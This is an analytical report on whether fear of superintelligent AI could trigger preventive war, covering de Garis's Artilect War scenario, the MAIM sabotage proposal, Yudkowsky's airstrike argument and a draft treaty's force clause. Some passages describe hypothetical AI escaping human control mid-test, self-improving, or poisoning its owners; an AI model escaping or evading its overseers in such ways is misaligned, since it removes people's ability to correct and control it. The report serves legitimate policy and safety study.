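# War to stop advanced AI, and whether this century's weapons are deadlier than the last century's

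## The question and the terms it needs

Since about 2000, a small number of scientists and strategists have argued that the attempt to build machines far more intelligent than people could end in war. Most of them expect a war among humans rather than against machines, in which people or governments who see the work as a mortal threat attack those doing it while an attack can still succeed. Some also argue that this war will kill more people than any war of the twentieth century because the weapons will be deadlier.

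This report examines two claims. The first is that a side that feared for its life because of AI would have the motive and the opportunity to use force to stop it. The second is that this century's weapons could make such a war deadlier than any in the last century. Hugo de Garis makes both claims in *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper that condenses his 2005 book, and he puts the dead in the billions. He gives 50 to 100 million for the Second World War, the deadliest of the last century. A war could therefore kill more people than any in the twentieth century and still be about twenty times smaller than the one he forecasts.

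Either claim can be true without the other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. A cyberattack that spoils a model's training might kill nobody, so attacks could be almost certain and still kill few people. War could also be unlikely but very deadly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over outwardly harmless research by a nuclear-armed rival, but if one of them did, the war would be between nuclear powers.

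The two questions are linked because leaders who expect a war to be ruinous have a strong reason not to start it. Evidence that weapons have become deadlier is therefore also, up to a point, evidence that nobody will use them to stop advanced AI.

### Superintelligence and the lead it might give

Hendrycks and his co-authors define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". "Nearly all" rules out most existing superhuman software, such as chess programs that beat every human at chess but can do nothing else. De Garis calls such a machine an "artilect", short for artificial intellect, and puts its intelligence at trillions of trillions of times the human level. Rendall and his co-authors require only that the machine be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. They distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence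 (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Some people maintain that AGI has already arrived, but superintelligence, Rendall and his co-authors write, remains a theoretical possibility.

How quickly AI becomes superintelligent matters a good deal for the risk of war. In an "intelligence explosion", AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research even faster. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible in the work AI coding agents now do for AI developers. They also report the sceptics' reply that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production before they change anything. If superintelligence develops slowly, rivals have years to copy it, bargain over it or get used to it. A government that wants to stop a rapid advance may have only months to act, and may not know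 when that period has begun.

A rival would dread a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead so great that its holder could impose its will on all others and keep that position. Hendrycks and colleagues call much the same thing a "strategic monopoly". They distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", a lesser advantage with which a state could subdue its adversaries in most contests but would still be vulnerable to their nuclear weapons. For example, a new cyberweapon that could wreck a country's power grid would be an enormous advantage, but a country with a working nuclear arsenal could still inflict unbearable damage in return.

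Much therefore depends on second-strike capability, the ability of nuclear forces to survive an attack and still retaliate. States get it mainly by hiding some weapons in submarines and moving others around on mobile launchers, so that no enemy can be sure of destroying them all at once. As long as both sides have it, neither can disarm the other. Hendrycks and colleagues list ways AI might undermine it: sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and reveal the submarines, systems that locate every mobile launcher, and missile defences good enough to stop whatever is left. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's objections that countermeasures could thwart such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. No experiment can settle this, but the risk of war may not depend on who is right, because governments act on what they believe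 about their arsenals. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to launch their weapons in a crisis.

Compute, the other material term, means the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to uranium in the nuclear age. They think a nation's power will come to depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Attackers can target compute because, unlike an algorithm, it has a physical location. Data centres are buildings with power supplies, and a large share of the world's advanced chips come from one island, Taiwan, which China claims. This vulnerability may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that, in the long run, better algorithms will make it possible to develop superintelligence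 on widely accessible hardware.

### Preemptive and preventive attack

A side attacks preemptively when it believes the enemy is about to strike. It attacks preventively when no attack is imminent but it expects the rival to be too strong later. People use the two words loosely, and governments benefit from this because "preemptive" sounds like self-defence.

Kurtulus (2007), in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, traces the narrow idea of preemption to an 1837 border incident between the United States and Canada. After British troops entered American territory, Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence so urgent that it left "no moment for deliberation". By that standard, preemption is a last-minute response, close to a reflex.

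The usual modern example is Israel's air attack of June 1967. Egypt had moved about 80,000 troops into the Sinai peninsula (a declassified CIA estimate gives 50,000), and all of Israel's neighbours except Lebanon had just joined a defence treaty. On 5 June, after three weeks of tension, the Israeli Air Force struck air bases in Egypt, Syria and Jordan and destroyed about 80 per cent of those countries' warplanes on the ground.

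Kurtulus doubts that the attack was preemptive. He argues that an attack counts as preemptive only if there is an acute crisis with both armies on high alert, both sides have offensive weapons that a first strike could destroy, and the two sides have roughly equal power to attack. He finds rough parity, because better Israeli training made up for larger Arab numbers. But the crisis had begun to ease by June, and the vulnerability was nearly all on one side. Egypt had done nothing to protect its aircraft and lost 304 of 419, while Israel had begun building underground shelters for its fighters after the 1956 war. Kurtulus also cites evidence that Israeli leaders worried mainly about the long-term collapse of their power to deter, which is a preventive motive. He calls his conclusion tentative because Israeli cabinet records were still closed when he wrote.

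His condition about vulnerable weapons is relevant to nuclear powers. A state whose forces can survive an attack can wait to see whether one comes. If it loses that second-strike capability, it has to decide early, with worse information.

Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981 is the clearer case of a preventive strike. No Iraqi attack was imminent, and Israel acted against a bomb that Iraq might one day have built. Within two weeks, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487* (1981), which strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter.

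The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises military measures. In *A More Secure World*, a United Nations panel (2004) said that a state may use force before it is attacked if the threatened attack is imminent, nothing else would prevent it and the response is proportionate. If the threat is not imminent, the state must take its evidence to the Security Council, which can choose to authorise preventive force. The panel refused to let states decide such cases for themselves because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

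Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, sought a standard between the reflex and the long-range calculation. He would allow a first strike against a present threat, shown by current and particular signs such as actual preparation for war, but not against mere growth in the other side's power. His test case was the Six-Day War of 1967. Kurtulus thinks this standard dangerously loosens the limits on first strikes. Even so, it would not permit most attacks on AI projects, because a rival that fills data centres with chips is growing in power, which Walzer thought insufficient to justify a strike.

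An intelligence explosion already under way would be the hardest case to classify. Rendall and colleagues judge that a state would be especially likely to risk war if its rival's leading AI systems were evidently going through one. Its leaders would no doubt call the danger imminent, but a capability would be imminent, not yet an attack. On the definitions used here, a strike then is still preventive, and so is the "first strike" that opponents of AI launch in de Garis's scenario before any artilect exists.

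International law leaves little room for such a strike. China and the United States lead in AI, and each holds a veto in the Security Council, so the Council could not authorise an attack on either against its will. A frightened government might attack anyway, but it would have no legal backing, and other states might treat it as the aggressor.

### Who would fight, and what they would fear

De Garis and Hendrycks divide the world differently, though they are often read as making the same prediction. De Garis groups people by belief. "Cosmists" want to build artilects, "Terrans" want to stop them, and "Cyborgs" want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. Each faction can include people from rival countries. De Garis puts the American and Chinese defence ministries both on the Cosmist side, because neither can risk letting the other get ahead in intelligent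 weapons, and their opponents may be their own citizens. Hendrycks and colleagues instead divide the world into states, which compete for power whatever their people believe about machines.

The attacker's identity makes a practical difference. A state has an air force, perhaps a nuclear arsenal, and territory its victim can strike in retaliation. A faction has none of these and, though it can burn a laboratory or murder an executive, it must capture a government before it can fight a major war. De Garis therefore has his Terrans seize power in a coup before the killing starts. Threats of retaliation also work less well on people who live among their intended victims.

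Two fears also cut across the two kinds of camp. One is that AI will escape everyone's control, and the other is that an enemy will keep control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues give both as reasons for a state to act. They argue that a country that loses control of its AI endangers all the others, and that a country that keeps control of a sufficiently powerful AI threatens the survival of its peers. The table shows the fears by camp.

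| | Fear that AI will escape everyone's control | Fear that a rival will control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Factions that differ in belief** | Terrans attack Cosmists, because the machines might exterminate all humans, including those who opposed building them. | Terrans attack Cyborgs, who would gain superhuman power for themselves; or citizens rise against a government that they expect to use AI for dictatorship. |
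| **States that compete for power** | A state sabotages another's reckless project, because an accident there would reach its own people. | A state attacks to keep its rival from a decisive strategic advantage. |

The lower right-hand box has the longest history, since states have gone to war over shifts in power for as long as historians have written about war. The left-hand column is newer. A project that its owners might lose control of is dangerous even if they mean no harm, and the usual tests for using force don't fit this case well. The United Nations panel, for example, wanted credible evidence of both capability and "specific intent".

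The two fears also call for different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. If a country proved to everyone that its superintelligence would do exactly as its government ordered, people who feared an escape could relax, but its rivals would have more reason to attack, because an obedient superintelligence is a better weapon. A state that fears escape also has grounds to stop its own programme and might accept a halt on both sides, while a state that fears only its rival may prefer to cripple the rival's programme and continue its own. An attack motivated by either fear could look the same to outsiders.

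### The debate since 2000

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine about technologies that can copy themselves. He asked scientists to give up some lines of research, but did not propose war. De Garis's book, published in 2005, described a war between factions. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, called in *TIME* magazine for an international ban on large AI training runs, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a data centre by airstrike if it defied the ban. He shared the Terrans' fear that the machines would kill everybody, but he wanted states to be the ones to use force.

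In 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* added the fear of a rival. It also introduced the idea that the threat of sabotage might keep the peace, and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Replies within months included a commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, and proposals for repairing the scheme from David Abecassis of Yudkowsky's institute. Fearon's defence of nuclear deterrence appeared the same year in a collection from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. Rendall and his co-authors returned to the question in October 2026. They list three dangers in a race to superintelligence: war, being overtaken by the other side, and losing control of the machines. They doubt that China has begun to race yet.

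## Hugo de Garis's argument that opponents of AI would strike first

Hugo de Garis, an Australian born in 1947, spent about twenty years trying to build artificial brains. He trained in mathematics and theoretical physics, earned a doctorate in AI in Brussels in his forties, and worked in Japan for eight years. In 2008 he began a four-year project at Xiamen University in China, with a budget of 3 million yuan, to assemble a brain from 15,000 small neural networks. The podcaster Nikola Danaylov (2012), in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, reports that de Garis retired in 2010 and began teaching advanced mathematics and physics in free online videos.

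De Garis produced his networks through what he calls evolutionary engineering rather than designing them by hand. A computer makes random changes to a population of circuits, scores each one's performance, keeps the best and repeats the cycle. In a 2001 draft of his book, he says he usually did not try to find out how the winning circuits worked, because there were too many and each was too complicated. His belief that nobody will be able to vouch for an artilect rests largely on this experience.

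He also wants artilects to exist. In the draft he calls himself a Cosmist "deep down" and a Terran in public. He asks readers to imagine a visitor who came to Earth three billion years ago, when bacteria were the only life, and altered them so they could never evolve into anything larger. There would have been no plants, no people and no Beethoven. He thinks that would have been a tragedy, even though larger creatures went on to eat bacteria in vast numbers, and that it would be a similar tragedy if humans never built artilects. But the Nazis murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he is horrified by the thought of being remembered as the "father of gigadeath". He wanted to warn people early enough that they could stop the Cosmists if most people chose to.

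De Garis, who argues that the Terrans would strike first, sides with the Cosmists himself. He admits that he chose the camps' names to favour the Cosmists and exaggerated the division between the camps for dramatic effect. He thinks most people are partly Terran and partly Cosmist.

### What each camp wants

De Garis gives the Cosmists both idealistic and practical reasons for building godlike AI. They find an eighty-year human life pitiful beside a universe billions of years old, and building a god gives them a religion compatible with their scientific beliefs. They also think curiosity is too deep in human nature to suppress. On the practical side, he expects artificial brains to become the world's largest industry and armies to depend on them.

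The Terrans' main fear is that artilects will come to see people as pests. They are also repelled by the thought of their own children turning into something alien, and they resent the Cosmists for risking other people's lives. In the draft, the Cosmists offer to compromise by doing their work on remote planets, but the Terrans refuse because the artilects could come back.

Some Cyborgs hope to prevent the quarrel by having everyone become an artilect together. De Garis calls this naive, since it would work only if all of humanity converted at the same rate. He estimates that the brain processes 10¹⁶ bits a second, and that a few cubic centimetres of the atomic-scale circuitry he foresaw would process 10³⁹. A person with that much circuitry in the skull would do only about one part in 10²³ of his thinking with his own brain. Terrans would regard him as a disguised artilect, and they would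 be more frightened than before because they could not tell him from an ordinary human by sight.

### The path to war

His argument has six steps:

1. People will be able to build artilects this century.
2. Nobody can show in advance that an artilect will be harmless.
3. The Terrans rank the survival of the species above the lives of a few million Cosmists.
4. Once artilects or advanced Cyborgs exist, humans will be too weak to defeat them.
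5. The Terrans must therefore strike before that happens.
6. The Cosmists can follow this reasoning too, so they arm themselves and prepare to hit back.

He concludes that there will probably be a major war late this century, and he expects it to kill billions.

In the 2008 paper, de Garis describes the conflict building up over decades. Household robots get smarter every year until their owners start to worry. Political parties form around the three camps. People then panic, assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn down robot factories. The Terrans seize a world government in a coup and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. The Cosmists, who have been expecting this, strike back immediately.

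In de Garis's scenario, machines do none of the fighting at this stage. In an interview with Bruno Bayley for *Vice*, he rejected the story of the *Terminator* films, in which humans fight robots, because he expects people to become afraid well before robots are intelligent enough to be dangerous.

The 2001 draft has a different plot, in which a clever machine does something terrible, such as poisoning its owners, and the United Nations tries to ban further progress. One country after another adopts Terran policies. A few hundred Cosmists then set up a secret colony on an asteroid, posing as miners, and develop a weapon, perhaps one based on molecular machines. War breaks out when the Terrans find them. De Garis calls this speculation and says the details matter little, because many different events could lead to the same war.

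The details matter more than de Garis allows. In one story the Terrans already control the governments and are hunting outlaws, while in the other they must overthrow a government before they can act. The stories share only the idea that two sides who hate each other and have similar weapons will fight a major war. He compares the dispute over artilects to the one over who should own capital, but the United States and the Soviet Union were bitterly divided over capital for some forty years, with enormous arsenals, and never fought a major war against each other.

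### Whether artilects are possible, and whether anyone could show they are safe

De Garis expected engineers to store one bit of information on a single atom by about 2020, so that an object the size of an apple would hold a trillion trillion bits. No such device exists, but this does little harm to his argument, because a machine many orders of magnitude less powerful than he imagined could still outwit everyone. He also conceded that speed alone is not intelligence, and looked to brain science to supply what was missing.

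The failed forecast does affect whether the Terrans could stop artilects without killing anyone. In the draft, de Garis worried that people might build artilects in their basements with molecular machinery, and that only a police state could then enforce a ban. Today's most capable AI systems depend on data centres, which inspectors can find. While that remains true, a ban is easier to enforce than he feared, and the Terrans have less reason to resort to extermination.

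His claim that nobody can show an artilect to be safe is harder to assess. According to 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012), he reasons that such a system will be too complex to understand, so the only way to learn how it behaves is to run it, and by then it may be too late. In the draft he has the Cosmists propose factory tests, and the Terrans answer that a machine of human intelligence might suddenly improve itself and escape control during the test.

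This argument proves less than he thinks. Doctors prescribe some medicines without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown what they do. A Terran would reasonably reply that a failed drug trial does not kill everyone, but that affects how much evidence we need, not whether we can get any. People who would accept a very small risk have something to negotiate about, though de Garis's Terrans want the risk to be zero.

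But a war could start simply because the Terrans are not persuaded. 33rd Square also reports that de Garis predicted Terran politicians would reject whatever the Singularity Institute (as Yudkowsky's institute was then called) told them about making AI friendly. This seems plausible, because a frightened government would not give much weight to assurances from people who want to build the machine or have staked their careers on making it safe.

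### A few million lives against the whole species

In the draft, de Garis has the Terrans appeal to self-defence. They argue that no jury will convict you for shooting a burglar who has started killing your family. But the Cosmists are only building something that might kill people later, and ordinary self-defence does not cover a preventive strike.

The Terrans' case for striking first is also weaker than de Garis makes it look, and far weaker if the Cosmists can fight back. About eight billion people are alive. If a purge killed five million Cosmists and ended the danger for good, it would save lives on average, counting only people now living, if the chance of extinction were otherwise greater than about 1 in 1,600. But de Garis forecasts a war that kills billions. If it killed four billion, the chance of extinction would have to be greater than one in two. Terrans who also cared about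 future generations would strike even if extinction were less likely than that, and some would reject the calculation because they consider the survival of the species non-negotiable.

De Garis partly acknowledges this when he describes the purge of millions and adds that such, at least, is the Terran plan. His war therefore requires the Terrans to misjudge their enemy badly, as leaders often have. But he also says the Cosmists will read the Terrans' arguments closely and prepare accordingly, and it is not clear why the Terrans would be so much worse at judging the Cosmists.

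In the draft, a new generation of Cosmists organises in secret a few decades after each Terran victory, and the cycle repeats until the Cosmists win. If that is right, the Terrans would be killing millions of people, and risking billions, only to delay the Cosmists' victory.

De Garis's best-known evidence for how bitter the dispute will be comes from his own lectures. He asks audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might decide to wipe us out. He had expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but the vote usually comes out between 60/40 and 40/60. His listeners had chosen to attend a talk about AI and had just heard a Cosmist give it, so the votes are weak evidence of public opinion. More importantly, he did not ask whether they would kill anyone to get their way. Someone can vote against building artilects and be just as opposed to murdering engineers. De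 Garis himself reports that most of his listeners were deeply ambivalent, whereas people who are ready to kill over an issue usually feel sure about it.

He does not expect the even split to last either. He guesses in the draft that most people will side with the Terrans when they have to choose, because fear will outweigh their more abstract sympathies. That would make a coup less necessary, since a large majority in a democracy can elect a government that bans the work. The Terrans would need to seize power only if governments refused to listen.

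### How long the chance to strike lasts

De Garis uses the term "first strike" time window for the period in which the Terrans can still win. It opens when people become frightened enough to act and closes when artilects or Cyborgs become too strong to defeat. War can happen only if the window stays open long enough for both sides to organise and arm.

Whether opponents would strike first depends on how quickly machines improve. De Garis expects slow progress up to the human level, because he thinks scientists will have to work out the brain piece by piece over many decades. He admits that this assumption may be wrong. If scientists need only a few of those pieces, artilects could escape human control in seconds, which would make the debate irrelevant. Very slow progress could also prevent a war. If robots get slightly cleverer every year for fifty years, no particular year is obviously the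 last chance to act, and he notes that people get used to almost anything. So the war he predicts requires either moderately fast progress or a shock such as a serious accident.

The Terrans may also be watching the wrong machines. In de Garis's account, household robots alarm the public, but he also says research laboratories can be a decade or more ahead of what the public knows. By the time household robots were frightening enough to bring the Terrans to power, the dangerous systems might already exist in a laboratory. A government with good spies would be more likely to notice in time than a popular movement.

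### The missing world government and the problem of the army

The coup in the 2008 paper requires a world government to overthrow, and none exists today. De Garis thought one was likely to exist by mid-century, though in 2001 he had written that there would probably not be one before 2050. He has campaigned for one, which he calls "Globa", and Danaylov describes his hope that the internet will help bring it about by spreading a common language and culture. Without a world government, the Terrans would have to take power in several countries at about the same time, or take over one country and then deal with the rest.

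He argues that "military momentum" puts the American and Chinese defence ministries on the Cosmist side, which makes this harder still. In the draft he also predicts that governments will protect their weapons laboratories even if most citizens want them closed, and that the laboratories will become more secretive as protests grow louder. He expects governments to try saboteurs for treason and replace them, and says the laboratories may over time screen recruits for Cosmist opinions.

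It is hard to see who would then carry out the coup, because people who seize a government by force usually need at least part of the army, and on his account the Cosmists are strongest in the armed forces. De Garis briefly wonders whether the protection would last "until the last minute". Soldiers have children too, and one of the accidents he imagines, robot soldiers running out of control, could turn officers against the programme. But a coup in one country would not remove the threat from its rival. A Terran government in Washington would face a Cosmist one in Beijing, or the reverse, and would have to bargain with it or attack it. An attack would start a war between states, which is not the war he describes.

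### Why expecting an attack can cause one

Even so, the last two steps of his argument describe a real danger that does not depend on a world government. Two sides that would both prefer peace can end up at war because each fears the other will strike. The table gives an example with invented numbers. Higher numbers are better, and the Terrans' result comes first in each box.

| | Cosmists hold back | Cosmists strike |
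|---|---|---|
| **Terrans hold back** | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Terrans strike** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

If each side trusts the other, both hold back and get 10. If the Terrans are certain that an attack is coming, they do better to strike and get 2 than to wait and get 0. Let *p* be the chance, as the Terrans see it, that the Cosmists will strike. Holding back is then worth 10(1 − *p*) to the Terrans on average, and striking is worth 6(1 − *p*) + 2*p*. Striking is worth more when *p* is above two-thirds.

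The Cosmists face the same choice, and each side knows it. Suppose the Cosmists buy weapons only to defend themselves. The Terrans cannot be sure of the reason, so their estimate of *p* goes up and they start to prepare. The Cosmists see the preparations and become more suspicious. If this continues until either side's estimate passes two-thirds, that side attacks, even though neither wanted a war.

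De Garis's Terrans are in a worse position than this, because the Cosmists go on building artilects even when neither side attacks. If dread of artilects lowers the value of mutual restraint from 10 to 7 for the Terrans, they will strike once *p* passes one-third. If that value falls below 6, they will strike even if they are sure the Cosmists would never attack them. The Cosmists can work this out, so they expect an attack and do better to strike as well. Better communication would not prevent the war de Garis predicts, because the Terrans fear what artilects will do later, not what the Cosmists intend now, and the Cosmists cannot make credible promises about artilects' later behavior. This is a version of the commitment problem.

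Cosmist weapons could help by making a strike less rewarding if the Terrans knew about them and could not destroy them, since the Terrans would then expect less than 6 from an attack. But in the draft the asteroid colony hides its weapon until the Terrans discover what the colony is for, so the weapon cannot deter them before then.

### What his critics have said

In *Why robots won't rule the world*, the AI researcher Chris Malcolm (2000) collected arguments against the idea that machines will replace us as the dominant form of life. He called such ideas "silly" and was surprised that so many educated people believed them. If he is right, the Terrans have nothing to fear, but they could still go to war, because de Garis's war requires only that the belief be widespread. Europeans executed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft even though there were no witches. Malcolm's scepticism does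 count against de Garis in one way, because if machines stop improving well short of the human level, the public will not see the yearly progress that is supposed to frighten it.

Kevin Warwick, a British cybernetics researcher, agreed with de Garis about the danger but not about the remedy. Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* reported in December 2000 that he expected machines to surpass us and make us their slaves unless we turned ourselves into cyborgs. De Garis's objection about the rate of conversion is strong here, since expensive technologies rarely reach everyone at once, but it doesn't show that those left behind would start killing. De Garis notes that a patient with a pacemaker is already a kind of cyborg, and pacemakers have not led to war. He would say that a brain implant is different, and perhaps it is, but his evidence is mostly his own sense of how people would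 react.

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci reads all this writing as theology. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) finds that popular books on AI share the main features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: people feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly one, and expect to receive purified bodies to live in it. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) counts de Garis among the writers who support this outlook, and notes his suggestion that physics may make vastly superhuman machines inevitable.

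De Garis fits awkwardly in Geraci's study. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, the better-known writers it covers, promise that people will upload their minds into machines and live forever, while de Garis predicts a war that will probably kill his readers' grandchildren. But he would not deny the religious element, since he calls Cosmism a religion for scientists. A belief can also resemble an old religion and still be true, and Geraci says his concern holds whether or not the predictions are accurate. If anything, Geraci's reading supports de Garis's argument, because people who think they are building a god will not give it up as readily as people who think they are building a product.

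Geraci's comparison with Japan fits de Garis's argument less well. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Minoru Asada told an interviewer that Japanese people tend to see a machine as a friend or partner. De Garis thinks fear of the unfamiliar is probably genetic, which would produce Terrans everywhere. If culture has as much influence as Geraci believes, Terrans may be common in some countries and rare in others. De Garis thought Japan might resist a worldwide ban, though he attributed this to its robot industry. The two sides would then be countries with their own armies, and the Terrans among them would not need a coup.

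## What today's opponents of superintelligence say about force

Superintelligence now has real opponents, not just the Terrans de Garis imagined, and some have drafted a treaty. Like the Terrans, the best-known opponents expect the machines to kill everyone, but they want governments to agree on a ban and attack only those who defy it. They condemn violence by private citizens.

### Yudkowsky's proposal of 2023

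Yudkowsky took this case to a general audience in March 2023, in TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangerous technologies, had just published an open letter asking AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Yudkowsky refrained from signing because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted to halt large training runs everywhere and indefinitely, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, governments would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and track all sales of AI chips.

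The uproar was over what he wrote next, that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips. He added that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was what it took.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his own advice might cause. Over the next two days, Yudkowsky added notes explaining that he meant conventional weapons and supports the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He would, however, accept the risk that the other country might retaliate with them. Vice's headline still had some basis, because Yudkowsky had also asked governments to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

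Yudkowsky thinks both world wars began because governments had not made clear what would make them fight, which is why he was so blunt. Suppose Russia is building a huge data centre and threatens to answer any attack with nuclear weapons. It expects Britain, America and China to back down, but they fear the data centre more than the bombs, so they attack. A plain warning might have prevented the war. Yudkowsky points out that this holds even if the data centre is harmless, because the allies will act on what they believe. This is the strongest part of his case, and people who think he is wrong about AI can accept it.

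He conceded that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance threatening to strike non-signatories would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor as a precedent. He did not expect governments to take his advice, and he expected everyone to die.

### The draft treaty and its clause on force

In November 2025, researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned the idea into legal text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published that year. They argue that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction.

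The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

They would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring it. Force would be of little use by then, because an air force can't destroy every computer in a country as it could a data centre.

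Article XII of the draft deals with what its authors call "Protective Actions". The table gives its main rules.

| | Rule in Article XII |
|---|---|
| **Who may act** | Any member state. It does not need the Executive Council's permission. |
| **Against whom** | Any state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, if credible evidence shows that it is breaking the rules in order to build or deploy superintelligence, or is about to. |
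| **What must come first** | Measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency. |
| **Permitted means** | Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, and military attacks on AI hardware and the facilities that directly support it. |
| **Forbidden aims** | Gaining territory, changing a regime, taking resources, or any broader military objective. |
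| **When force must stop** | When the coalition certifies that the work has ended, when it has verified the surrender or destruction of the chips, or when the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed. |
| **Who judges the attack** | The Executive Council, afterwards. If it finds the attack unjustified, it can call for sanctions on the attacker. |

The attacker must also publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate and not to treat a measured attack as aggression.

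Under this draft, a surprise inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory, whereas a strike on a site needs no vote. If either government suspected the other of cheating, it might have only its own spies to rely on, and would then have to choose between trusting its rival and attacking it.

Scher and colleagues base Article XII on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and call such attacks pre-emptive. On the definitions used here, most would be preventive, because the article requires only that work on superintelligence be imminent. They would presumably answer that a finished superintelligence would be the attack, and that by then nobody could stop it. Members would have accepted this reasoning when they signed, but other countries would not have, and obligations under the UN Charter override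 those under any other treaty.

### How strong the case for force is

The case for force has three premises: superintelligence is likely to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, a ban will fail unless someone enforces it, and limited force does less harm than letting a forbidden project continue.

Most experts are less sure of the first premise than Yudkowsky. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. They argue that even 10 per cent is a far higher risk than governments accept from any other technology. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader said that people who know their estimate is an outlier should be wary of extreme action based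 on it. The reader objected less to recommending such action to governments, which will also hear from more typical experts.

Suppose an air strike on a data centre had an even chance of ending the danger for good, and a nuclear war would kill two billion of the eight billion people alive. If the data centre had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, the strike would save 400 million lives on average, and it would be worth making as long as its chance of causing a nuclear war was below 20 per cent. If the data centre had a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone, that limit would fall to 0.2 per cent.

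The relevant risk is therefore from one particular data centre, which surveys about AI in general do little to measure. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times the computation that the treaty would allow, and the model has not caused human extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that the limit should be low because nobody knows where the danger begins and better algorithms will get more out of the same computation. That is a reasonable way to set a limit for inspectors, but a run slightly over the limit would be a poor reason to risk a nuclear war. Article XII does require that the work be aimed at superintelligence, but foreign governments would find it much harder to determine the aim of the work than to see buildings and power lines.

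### Nuclear powers, pretexts and states that refuse

On the same forum, a reader who put the chance of catastrophe below 20 per cent called the plan "absolutely insane" and thought bombing Chinese data centres would be suicidal. Another pointed out that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. A third answered that Israel had nuclear weapons and its targets did not. The precedents Scher and colleagues give for Article XII, including the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, have the same weakness.

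In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) considers what to do if North Korea, which has perhaps 50 nuclear bombs, stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre. He would have diplomats explain that America and China were terrified and would destroy the building with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with its nuclear bombs, because that would end badly for it. He is probably right about this case, since losing one building would not threaten the regime the way a nuclear exchange would.

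China is a harder case. Yudkowsky's defenders can say that nobody would need to bomb China, because the treaty does not start until China has joined. But China or America might cheat after joining, and the treaty would then entitle the other to attack. The cheating government would have promised not to retaliate, but it is unlikely to keep that promise when it has just broken the treaty's main one.

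There may also be little time for diplomacy. Scher and colleagues would keep the world's AI chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and they accept that a cheat might then move quickly. If the chips were scrapped, a cheat might need ten years or more to rebuild. Under the draft, a member under suspicion has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough for accusers to wait for a ruling. They also mention milder safeguards that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let America and China permanently shut off each other's chips. A switch could replace an air strike without killing anyone, but each government would be giving its rival a way to cripple its AI industry.

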